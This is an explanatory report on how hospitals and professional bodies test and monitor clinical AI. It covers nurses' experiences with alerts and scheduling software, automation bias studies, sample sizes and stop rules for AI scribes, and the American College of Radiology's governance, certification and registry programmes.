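Getting a colleague to act on an alert can take skill. Duke University Hospital introduced a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. Specialist nurses watched its scores on a tablet and telephoned the doctors treating high-risk patients. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), a study of the project, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins found that the nurses read patients' charts before calling, chose moments when the doctor was likely to listen, and worked out how to raise the subject without seeming to challenge the doctor's judgement.

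None of this was part of the model, so its accuracy figures don't include it. Another hospital could install Sepsis Watch and match its accuracy but get little benefit if it assigned nobody to make the calls. The study was based on interviews and observation, so it explains how the alert came to be used but can't show how many patients the nurses' work saved.

Surveys cover more people in less depth. More than 2,000 nurses answered a National Nurses United survey, and half said that their employers used algorithms to analyse health records. Of that half, 69% said that their own assessments had conflicted with the computer's rating of how much care a patient needed, according to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. Some nurses said that automated handoff reports, which brief the next shift, had left out infections or weakened immunity.

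A union conducted this survey of its own members (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*), and that union campaigns against the way hospitals are introducing AI. The 69% figure includes both nurses who disagreed with the software once and those who disagree with it daily, and it doesn't show whether the nurses or the software were right. The handoff complaint is more useful because a hospital can check a sample of reports for missing infections.

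The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives a more detailed account in *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), which examines software for scheduling, patient monitoring and charting. The research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 nurses from six states and workshops with about 60, all members of National Nurses United, according to the Chinese news service 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common the problems are.

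HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, uses Timpani, a scheduling tool it developed with the software company Palantir, in about 130 hospitals. Nurses described six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and an intensive care unit left badly short of staff. Amber Retzloff, a Florida critical care nurse and union leader, said that on some recent shifts all four of her colleagues were junior, and that guiding them forced her to delay care for the sickest patients, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026).

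HCA replied that nobody can judge the software on the opinions of 16 union members, and that nursing leaders make the final decisions. It has also said that Timpani cut the time managers spend making schedules from 10–20 hours a month to one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. Both sides could be right, because the nurses are complaining about the hours they themselves now spend swapping shifts and about who is on duty with them. HCA Healthcare (2025) lists the right mix of experience among Timpani's benefits, so the company could settle much of the argument by publishing how many shifts had mostly junior nurses before and after Timpani was introduced.

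For monitoring, Wells and Park chose Oxevision, a camera system that measures a patient's pulse and breathing from a distance. Even a correct alert from a monitor takes a nurse away from other work. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real nurses. While she is with one patient, a remote nurse interrupts to send her to another who might fall. Susan also spends part of her shift checking AI-written summaries and orders for mistakes.

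Charting software has satisfied users too. At Advocate Health, a US hospital group, more than 80% of users reported meaningful time savings from a note-drafting tool that nurses had helped design, according to *AI won't fix nurse burnout. Nurses will*, an employer's opinion piece in Fierce Healthcare. The piece deserves the same caution as the union's survey. In both cases, the useful measure is the time saved on writing minus the time spent on corrections.

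### Patients whom the software handles badly

In Susan's story, an older man throws a shoe at a screen because the AI nurse on it can't understand his accent, and he doesn't know how to arrange his follow-up appointments. The story is a composite, so it can't show how often speech software fails in this way, but such failures can go unnoticed when average accuracy is high.

Overall accuracy figures can also obscure errors on rare messages. A nurse quoted by Local News Matters imagined a heart patient who asks for more nitroglycerin because of chest discomfort. Software might treat the message as a routine refill and send it to the pharmacy, while a nurse would recognise a possible emergency. If one message in 1,000 were of this kind, software that got all of them wrong and everything else right would be 99.9% accurate.

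A patient's language can also affect how managers judge a nurse's performance. Seven current and former nurses on Kaiser's telephone advice line told The Markup that calls longer than 15 minutes routinely led to criticism or performance meetings. Calls with an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. If the nurses' account is right, the time limit most affects patients who speak little English.

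In 2024 Kaiser also tested AI that rated the empathy and tone of nurses' voices. One nurse said it graded them wrongly "all the time". Nurses signed a petition against it, and the test ended that November, although union representatives heard it might return. Kaiser told The Markup that it doesn't use average call time to assess performance and that people review the output of its call-centre tools. It declined to answer questions about the empathy software.

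There is no direct evidence that any of this harmed patients. The Markup's newsroom requested complaints to the state regulator in 2024 and found none about Kaiser's call times. The nurses can't provide any either, because they rarely learn what happens to a caller after the call.

### Why staff can't be the only safeguard

Having a clinician make the final decision, a safeguard hospitals often cite in response to worries about AI, protects patients only if the clinician notices when the software is wrong. Clinicians often don't notice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output despite evidence against it. Describing pop-ups about late tasks, a California nurse told The Sacramento Bee (2025) that a colleague who lacked confidence "might just do it because the computer tells you".

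For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked what was causing it. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, lowered it by about 11 points.

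The researchers also tried showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. With the biased model, these parts were often irrelevant, which should have been a warning. Accuracy still fell by about 9 points, compared with 11 when those parts weren't shown, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy dropped from 82% to 46%, and the least experienced readers' from 80% to 20%.

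Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 trained doctors in Pakistan advice from a chatbot on six cases. The group whose advice had errors planted in three of the cases scored 73%, while the other group scored 85%.

In all three experiments the patients existed only on paper or on screen. A doctor at the bedside has more information and more reason to be careful. But deployed systems are usually wrong less often than the ones tested, and people may check less carefully when errors are rare.

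Staff can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert after a run of false ones.

### Turning complaints into measurements

One person's experience is usually too small a sample to judge a system by. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's sepsis alerts used to be correct, and a nurse finds that only 2 of her last 20 were. Results at least that poor would occur about one time in five even if nothing had changed. If ten nurses pool their records and find that 20 of 200 were correct, the chance of results at least that poor with no change in the system is well under one in a thousand.

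Pooling staff reports doesn't remove their bias. Nurses who dislike a system may report more of its errors, and a ward with many reports may simply have a manager who encourages them. Staff also won't report a wrong output if they all trust it. So a hospital shouldn't treat the number of reports as an error rate, but it can use their content to decide what to measure.

| What staff report | What the hospital could measure |
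|---|---|
| Too many alarms | Alerts per nurse per shift, and the share that changed a patient's care |
| Late or missing inputs | Delay between an observation and its entry in the record; share of sepsis cases with no usable score |
| Badly staffed shifts | Shifts with too few experienced nurses, before and after the software |
| Drafts that need correcting | Minutes spent on corrections, and serious errors in a random sample |
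| Speech software that fails for some patients | Error rates by language and accent |

HCA says it already uses corrections from doctors and nurses who check AI-written text to train the software further, according to *Google-powered nurse handoff gains traction at HCA* in Becker's Hospital Review. This can fix errors that staff notice and correct, but not an alert that never sounded or a schedule that nurses had no way to change. To find those problems, the hospital needs to review a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody complained about.

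## How can clinicians and engineers divide the work of checking one system?

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Staff complaints can show a hospital where its scribe goes wrong, but the hospital still needs a test that could lead it to stop using the software. The work has eight steps, and one sensible way to divide them is this:

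| Step | Who has the knowledge | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use | Clinicians who will use it; the maker's engineers | Governance group |
| List the harms | Doctors, nurses, interpreters, patients, engineers | Governance group, but anyone can add a harm |
| Turn each harm into a measure | Clinicians define the error; analysts define how to count it | Clinical safety lead |
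| Set the pass mark | Clinicians and patients | Governance group, including patient members |
| Choose the sample | Statistician | Statistician, within the hours management funds |
| Collect user reports | Everyone who writes or reads the notes | Patient-safety team |
| Investigate failures | Engineers trace the cause; clinicians judge the harm | Both must accept the explanation |
| Continue, change or stop | Everyone above | A named clinician, applying a rule written in advance |

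### Defining a serious error

A statement of intended use should be narrow enough to test, such as "drafts notes of adult clinic visits in English, which the doctor reads before signing". Engineers know what the maker designed the AI scribe to do, while clinicians know that their colleagues will also use it for telephone calls and visits with an interpreter. The hospital must either test those uses or forbid them.

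In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. An engineer checking the format would find nothing wrong with such a note, but a doctor would know that the next reader will assume a colleague observed the findings.

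The definition of an error can matter more than the choice of scribe. Fox and colleagues used AI models as reviewers and found at least one failure in 31% of 565 notes. When they changed only the instructions, one model upheld 9% of suspected errors under the strict version and 79% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the notes they re-reviewed contained a failure. Clinicians looked at 13 of the more important errors that the strict standard had rejected and thought all 13 were real.

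An error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a clinician review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found hallucinations (invented content) in 1.47% of them. If each note has 30 sentences and errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination. A vendor could therefore quote 1.47% and a hospital 36% for the same software.

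A severity scale makes an error count more useful. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in California. Doctors rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Wrongly recording that a patient had diabetes rated a 4. Of 356 draft notes, 19 (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be about 3% to 8%.

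On those figures, a scribe would almost certainly fail a pass mark of "under 1% of drafts with a serious error". The hospital could apply the pass mark to signed notes instead, which tests the doctor and the software together and is closer to what affects patients. Of the 960 pilot notes with editing data, doctors left 15% unedited. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the rest, about 0.8% of all notes would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error. Doctors probably leave the better drafts alone, which would lower that figure, but they can also miss errors in the notes they edit.

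### How many notes to review

Suppose the governance group wants evidence that fewer than 1% of signed notes contain a serious error. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no serious errors in n randomly chosen notes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of notes contained a serious error, the chance of finding none in 300 notes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if reviewers find no serious error in 300 notes, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n notes without a serious error.

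| Clean notes | Serious-error rate is probably below | Review time at six minutes a note |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, 300 clean notes support a limit of 2%. They are most likely to miss omissions, because the note doesn't show what was left out, so they have to remember it or find it in the transcript. Six minutes may be too short for that.

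Automated review is cheaper but also misses omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could spot single facts removed from notes. The better of two methods caught only 37% of the omissions. A hospital could use such a tool to find additional errors, but not to confirm that a note has none.

A mixed sample of 300 notes also reveals little about smaller groups of patients. If a tenth of visits are in Spanish, the sample will contain about 30 of them, too few to support a limit below 10%. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect trouble in these visits. The researchers scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into simulated Spanish–English consultations. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. When the interpreter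 had mistranslated or left out something the patient said, one scribe repeated the mistake in 8 of 10 cases and the other in all 10.

The simulation was small, and hospitals have published little to compare it with. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six peer-reviewed reports of scribes in real use and found that none analysed results by language. She recommends oversampling multilingual visits.

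A hospital needs 1,500 clean notes to support the 1% limit separately in five language groups, and reviewing them at six minutes each takes 150 hours. At the $100 an hour that Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used for clinicians' time in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, the review would cost $15,000. Some reviewers must also understand both languages, because an English transcript of the interpreter's words can't show what the interpreter left out.

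A doctor who attends a one-hour governance meeting every month spends 12 hours a year on it, and at that rate 150 hours of review would take more than 12 years. Doctors may not find the time if they aren't paid. UC Davis asked 31 volunteers to assess 20 notes each and got 356 of the 620 assessments, despite repeated reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. The pilot didn't test whether payment would have produced the rest, but a hospital that needs 1,500 reviews would be unwise to rely on unpaid reviewers. Without the reviews, the clinicians on the committee have little evidence to vote on except what the vendor shows them.

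### Deciding in advance when to stop

Suppose the reviewers find one serious error in the 300 notes. By then the hospital has paid for the scribe and many doctors like it. Someone will suggest that the reviewers were too strict, or that checking another 100 notes would settle the matter. If the committee keeps adding notes until the result looks acceptable, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

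A hospital can allow for one or two serious errors if it plans a larger sample from the start, about 475 notes for one error or 630 for two. The larger samples are worth considering because even a scribe with a true serious error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has a 78% chance of making at least one such error in 300 notes and failing a test that allows none.

The hospital also needs a rule for suspending the scribe early, such as when 3 of the first 100 notes contain a serious error. This rule would suspend a scribe with a true serious-error rate of 5% about 88% of the time, and would wrongly suspend one with a rate of 1% about 8% of the time. A statistician can calculate those figures for any rule, but the governance group has to choose which rule to use. Some events should lead to suspension after a single case, such as one patient's details appearing in another's note, because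 the cause could affect every patient.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends warning and stop thresholds, so that a bad result leads first to an investigation and, if safety is at risk, to temporary suspension.

The same division of work applies to drift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat monitoring as a statistical test of whether performance has dropped by more than a set amount, τ:

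M₀ − M₁ > τ

Engineers can test whether a model's performance now (M₁) has dropped too far below its performance before deployment (M₀). The threshold (τ) should be the smallest drop that matters clinically, which clinicians are better placed to judge. The paper covers only predictive models, but a hospital could apply the idea to AI-written notes by measuring performance as the share without a serious error.

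A seat on the committee is still useful while the hospital is writing these rules. Once the results are in, a clinician who can point to an agreed threshold is in a much stronger position than one who must outvote colleagues who want to keep the scribe.

### A company's system: Hyperscribe

Shah and colleagues describe how Canvas Medical, which makes electronic health records, combined clinicians' judgement, user reports and technical monitoring to check Hyperscribe, an AI agent it developed. Hyperscribe turns a recorded conversation into separate entries in the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. It was used in a group of practices that use the company's records, so the company did much of what a hospital would do in the steps above.

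Twenty clinicians wrote scoring rubrics for 823 cases, 736 from real visits and the rest synthetic. Two clinicians worked separately on each case. Each read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of the software, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a rubric, a list of things a good note should contain, with a weight for each. An AI model used the rubrics to score notes from 0 to 100%.

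To check that the AI applied a rubric as its author intended, the team had it score the author's best and worst notes three times each. They accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed, and the team selected 1,646 for the benchmark.

This is a strict test of whether the AI can reproduce a clinician's preference, but it doesn't test whether other clinicians share that preference, and often they didn't. In the companion paper on rubrics, Shah and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.57 between the two clinicians' rubrics, which means the rubrics put roughly 70–80% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

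The team ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on all the cases before deciding what to release. Meanwhile, users sent in 107 comments between September and December 2025, and the software logged its own errors and delays at each stage.

| Source of evidence | What it found | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores | Median of 84% in the first version | Compared each new version on the same cases |
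| User comments | Treatment plans too short; a father's psychiatric history recorded as the patient's; no way to stop a paused recording | Changed how the software detects instructions, told it to distinguish speakers, redesigned the controls |
| Technical logs | Errors in 6.6% of attempts to write a note during the experiments | Relied on automatic retries, which raised completion to 99.6% |

The sources worked best together. A user reported the mistake about the father, and the logs let engineers trace it to vague instructions at the stage that interprets the transcript. The engineers rewrote those instructions and changed the speech-recognition supplier, and complaints of this kind then fell to two. The rubrics could not have revealed the problem with the stop button, because they score only finished notes.

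By December the share of comments reporting errors had fallen from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise had risen from 14% to 45%. These figures come from a small number of comments by early adopters and don't measure error rates. They would also improve if annoyed users stopped writing in.

The median rubric score rose from 84% to 95%, but clinicians' feedback may have contributed little to the increase. The median stayed at about 84% through three rounds of changes to the prompts and data formats, then jumped when the company switched to newer AI models. The earlier changes could still have fixed uncommon errors that barely affect a median.

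A median score of 95% also does not mean that the notes were safe. If a rubric gives the correct dose 2 points out of 10, a note with the wrong dose can still score 80%. A hospital that used this method would need to count serious errors separately.

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the work, including training. At $100 an hour, their time cost about $92,000, compared with about $25,000 for computing. An AI model could write a rubric for 2 cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician. In the last three versions, the AI's rubrics agreed with clinicians' rankings about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, partly because the notes had become so similar in quality that clinicians agreed less. Shah and colleagues recommend using both kinds of rubric, with enough written by clinicians to check the AI's.

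Shah and colleagues don't break down the 20 evaluators by profession. They describe medical assistants entering vital signs, but no role for patients or interpreters. Canvas Medical paid for the study and employed four of its authors. Clinicians defined a good note, but the paper describes no vote for them on which version to release and no threshold for suspending the software. Its example of a problem needing longer research is "cross-patient data contamination" with an unclear cause, which would be a good reason for a hospital to suspend the software immediately.

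### A hospital's system: Scout at Duke Health

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, built its own tool, Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Duke Health made the checks on Scout stricter as more people used it. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff can save an instruction, such as one for drafting a discharge summary, and share it with colleagues.

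| Users of the saved instruction | Evidence that Duke requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every answer |
| About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least 5 cases |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety, with central review |
| All eligible staff | Approval by the governance group and continuing automated audits |

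The thresholds are low if they are the only check. With five cases, a success rate over 85% means getting all five right, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Thirty runs without a failure lower that upper limit to about 10%. That may be acceptable for a handful of users who check each answer. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the numbers. Of 752 saved instructions, only two had completed the final stage by August 2026. The framework sets out what an instruction needs to advance, but not what result would lead Duke to withdraw it.

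Two faults that Duke found in spring 2026 show why the work needs both professions. Clinicians testing a discharge summary noticed that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only someone who knew how doctors write about doses could see the mistake. The team instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first for that summary and later for every user. The technical team found that a search could fail partway through, leaving Scout to answer without evidence. They moved the evidence check to just before Scout answers and added two automatic tests that run before every release.

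When Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts in July 2026, it included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants but not registered nurses. The 148 registered nurses who already had access through earlier trials had used it more than attending physicians had (36 tasks each compared with 28), though these nurses may have been unusually keen. They asked Scout to calculate or judge something in 43% of their tasks, compared with 15% of tasks overall. Tests based mainly on doctors' requests for summaries would therefore miss much of what nurses would do with Scout.

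## What checks have professional bodies written?

Duke Health wrote its own rules for Scout, but many small hospitals couldn't do the same. A professional body can write one set of rules for a whole specialty. Radiologists have done the most to write such rules, partly because they have the most AI to check. At least 80% of the medical AI that the FDA has cleared is for radiology, according to Tessa Cook, who chairs the informatics commission of the American College of Radiology. Nearly 90% of the college's members who answered a survey use some form of AI.

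In May 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) adopted a practice parameter (its term for a guideline) on imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The parameter covers software that reads or measures images, as well as generative AI such as programs that draft reports. It does not cover scheduling or billing software.

### What radiology practices should do

Under the parameter, every radiology practice should have a governance group that oversees AI from selection to withdrawal. The adopted text from ACR gives the group these tasks:

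| Task | What the practice should do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List every deployed model with its version, start date, purpose, test results and contacts | Who keeps the list up to date |
| Local acceptance testing | Have local experts test the model on local data, using measures agreed beforehand and suited to the relevant groups of patients | Which measures, how many scans and what pass mark |
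| Monitoring | Track performance and check that it is as expected | How often, and how big a drop matters |
| Overrides | Optionally, count how often users reject or change the AI's results | What rate calls for an investigation |
| Adverse events | Periodically review complications that AI may have contributed to, as part of existing peer review | How often, and whom to tell |
| Withdrawal | Retire models "as necessary" | When it is necessary |

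An inspector could verify much of the middle column by asking for the inventory, the minutes of the group's meetings and the date it chose its measures. But a practice could agree in advance that its software may miss half of all brain bleeds, and if the software then missed half, the practice would still have followed the parameter.

Leaving the pass mark open is reasonable because any pass mark is partly a value judgement, and the right one depends on the tool's job. A tool that moves urgent scans up the queue can acceptably miss more than one that decides which scans go unread. But ACR could have set a maximum interval between reviews or a minimum precision for the test, since these depend much less on local values. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, a practice needs about 60 scans that show a bleed, or roughly 1,200 consecutive scans if 5% show one. Without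 a minimum, a practice can test 50 scans, only two of which show a bleed, and report that the software caught both.

The parameter also has no rule for when to stop using an AI tool. ACR listed "stop rules" among the subjects it covers when announcing the parameter, but the adopted text contains none. A practice that wants one has to write its own, like the rule for suspending an AI scribe after 3 serious errors in 100 notes.

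Counting overrides is optional, and ACR suggests using the results to find users who need more training and models that perform badly. The pattern of overrides can help distinguish the two. If one radiologist rejects 30% of the software's results and her colleagues reject 5%, the practice should look at her cases first, although she may be the only one checking properly. If everyone's rate triples in the week after a scanner upgrade, the software is more likely to be the problem.

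### Who sits on the governance group

The governance group needs at least one physician or other qualified end-user, meaning a licensed practitioner who is trained to use the AI and can interpret the images without it. The remaining members should reflect the other roles the parameter lists: medical physicists, IT staff, data scientists, technologists (who operate the scanners), developers, administrators, and legal, compliance and privacy staff.

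The list includes neither nurses nor patients. A practice may invite them, but a group with one radiologist and no patients would comply. Leaving out patients matters most when the group chooses its pass mark, because patients and professionals can weigh false alarms very differently. Leaving out nurses probably does less harm in radiology than it would for a sepsis alert, but software that flags a suspected stroke still creates work for emergency department nurses, who would be the first to know if most of the flags were false.

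The rules on conflicts of interest are more specific. ACR expects members to be impartial about the product under review, so someone who developed a model should stay out of the discussion about deploying it. The clinical champion, who asks for a new tool and argues for it, should not belong to the group at all. This is sensible because the champion may have staked some reputation on the tool. But the parameter doesn't ask members to declare shares or consulting fees, so the group may not find out about financial conflicts.

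### ARCH-AI, a certificate based on the site's own word

ACR began recognising hospitals for good AI management in June 2024, two years before it adopted the parameter, through a programme called the ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI (ARCH-AI). A site earns recognition by attesting that it meets the programme's criteria, which are similar to the parameter's but looser. ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires a governance group, an inventory, a documented process for local testing, a cybersecurity or compliance check before deployment, and "a mechanism" for monitoring. The group must include a clinical champion, whom the later parameter excludes.

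Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, describe the criteria as "intentionally not prescriptive", so that each organisation can fit them to its own circumstances. This is close to an official explanation, because Cook chaired the parameter's writing committee and the other two work for ACR. Such flexibility is reasonable for a new programme that wants hospitals to join, but it means that a patient can learn from the ARCH-AI badge only that the hospital has a process for testing its AI, not what the results were.

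Thirteen US health systems had earned recognition by December 2024, according to Southcoast Health (2024), one of the thirteen. The total later rose to 22 systems with 965 facilities, and more than 50 other systems were working towards it, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. The 22 systems averaged 44 facilities each, so the early members were mostly large organisations. Independent hospitals test their AI less often and most need outside help.

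The first sites outside the US joined in 2026. When LMU University Hospital Munich became the first site in the European Union, it was one of three in Europe, according to the hospital's *LMU Radiology receives first EU-wide certification for the safe and quality-assured use*. The other two were in Switzerland.

ACR always planned to retire ARCH-AI once it had an accreditation programme, but it can't accredit practices for a technology until it has adopted a practice parameter, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*. It launched the accreditation programme on December 1, 2026. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) describes it as the first in the world for radiology facilities that use AI. Ten pilot sites will start in 2027, and ACR will evaluate how they govern, deploy and monitor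 AI, according to Jeffries' *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (2026).

In ACR's other accreditation programmes, peer reviewers examine a practice's images, staff qualifications, equipment and policies. If the AI programme works the same way, someone outside the practice will check for the first time whether its statements are true. Reviewers will still need a benchmark for a practice's results, and the parameter doesn't supply one.

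### Assess-AI and the radiologist's report

One possible source is Assess-AI, a registry that ACR launched in November 2024 to collect results from AI in routine use. ARCH-AI sites must register for it. For every scan, the practice sends details of the scan and scanner, the AI's result, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. The practice first removes all identifying information except the scan date.

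A commercial language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding inside the skull. The registry compares that answer with the imaging AI's result. The concordance rate is the share of scans on which the two agree. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth", because the model infers it from the report and no radiologist labels the scan.

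ACR's technical paper on Assess-AI, published in the college's journal in 2026, also describes how hospital staff can check cases where the AI's result and the report differ. They can open the scan, the report and the AI's result side by side and work out which was wrong. By May 2026 the registry covered at least a dozen uses, including blood clots in the lung, collapsed lungs and neck fractures. The paper explains how the registry works but doesn't report a trial of whether practices that join make fewer errors.

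Tracking concordance is a good way to spot change. Coombs and colleagues give the example of a scanner upgrade that lowers the concordance rate for one model. A practice can filter its results by scanner and software version, find the cause, and raise it with the vendor. A single radiologist would struggle to notice a small drop spread over hundreds of scans. The method also needs no extra work from radiologists, who often resist requests to grade the AI's results as they go.

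A high concordance rate says much less about how good the software is. Suppose two products each read 1,000 head scans, of which 50 show a bleed, and the radiologists' reports are all correct. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Bleeds caught | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Agreement with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 96% |
| Product B | 20 | 30 | 10 | 96% |

Product A catches twice as many bleeds as the other product, but both have the same concordance rate. A practice therefore has to look at the two kinds of disagreement separately, which it can do because the registry lets it list the discordant cases.

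Reports also aren't always correct, and the radiologists may have seen the AI's result before writing them. If radiologists came to rely on product A and overlooked five of the ten bleeds it misses, its concordance rate would rise to 96.5% while care got worse. The registry would record those five scans as agreement, so nobody would have a reason to open them. Finding such cases requires someone to read a sample of scans without seeing the AI's result or the report.

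The problem will be greater for AI that drafts the report itself. ACR said in July 2026 that it was working to add this kind of AI to Assess-AI. If a radiologist accepts a draft unchanged, the final report will match the software's perfectly even if the software was wrong, so ACR will need a different comparison for these products.

Turning a report into a yes or no also introduces errors. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method on 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals that used a commercial AI tool to detect bleeding. Nine language models read the radiologists' conclusions. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones that disagreed with the AI tool, and found 14% too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. For example, a report that said only "no change" might mean an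 old bleed or none. Among the clear reports, the best language model found 85% of those that described a bleed. Models often mistook scalp bruising for bleeding inside the skull.

The choice of language model also changed the imaging AI's score. Flanders and colleagues scored the tool with a correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.52 when one language model supplied the answers and 0.57 when nine voted. The tool's results on the scans were identical both times, so a registry that switched language models could mistake the change in score for drift. Flanders and colleagues also cite a larger study with far fewer problems. In a sample of 200 scans that the AI had flagged, a language model misread one report, and none was ambiguous. The researchers in that study had first developed their instructions to the model on real reports, as ACR says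 it does.

### Comparing one site with the rest

Each practice sees its own concordance rate for a product next to the national rate, and can compare itself with facilities of a similar type and location. It can't see the figures of any other named organisation. The chart marks the practice with a green star and shows a 95% confidence interval for the national rate (Stjepanovic, 2025, *Assess-AI Report User Guide*).

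A practice could easily misread this chart. If a product agrees with reports on 96% of 100,000 scans nationally, the interval around that rate runs from about 95.9% to 96.1%. A hospital with 400 scans a month and the same underlying rate would get from about 94% to 98% by chance, so its star would fall outside the national interval in about nine months out of ten. The hospital should calculate an interval for its own rate before it investigates.

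A second limit of national comparison is that if a product does badly everywhere, every practice using it will look normal. ACR could notice this because it holds everyone's data and can compare products, but the practices can see only how far they are from the average.

Only four health systems were fully live in the registry when Radiology Business reported that 22 had joined ARCH-AI. Dozens more were signing contracts or setting up. Registering for the registry is enough for ARCH-AI, so a site can earn the badge before it sends any data.

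The fee is probably not the main obstacle. It runs from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for those new to ACR's registries. A practice also needs people to connect its systems and investigate the disagreements, which may well cost more. The fees give ACR a financial interest in making registration a condition of recognition.

Practices that don't join can make the same comparison by hand. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with reports was fairly common because it is simple. But ten of the participants weren't monitoring their AI at all, in most cases because their projects were at an early stage.

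### Can a court use the standard?

In the preamble to the parameter, ACR calls it an educational tool that should not be used to establish a legal standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a competent practitioner. ACR also cautions against using it in lawsuits over a practitioner's clinical decisions. A footnote cites two court cases that support different conclusions.

In the first, *Iowa Medical Society v. Iowa Board of Nursing* (2013), doctors' organisations challenged state rules that let advanced practice nurses supervise fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray imaging. They relied partly on an ACR technical standard. ACR's description of such documents as educational weakened their case, because it led the Iowa Supreme Court to refuse to treat the standard as a national one for who may perform the procedure.

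The second, *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003), came before the Arizona Court of Appeals. A woman had sued a radiologist because nobody told her about an abnormality on a chest X-ray she had for a job. In a concurring opinion, which doesn't bind other courts, a judge wrote that specialty organisations' published guidelines are useful in deciding what a doctor owes a patient, even though ACR's standards do not themselves establish the standard of care.

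Neither case involved AI, but together they suggest that a disclaimer can stop a professional standard from working like a regulation, but may not keep it out of a negligence case. If a patient's lawyer cited the parameter against a hospital that never tested its software, the hospital could reply that the parameter allows departures and that it had good reasons for one. That reply would be stronger if the hospital had written down its reasons at the time, as ACR suggests practitioners consider doing when their approach to a patient differs substantially from the guidance.

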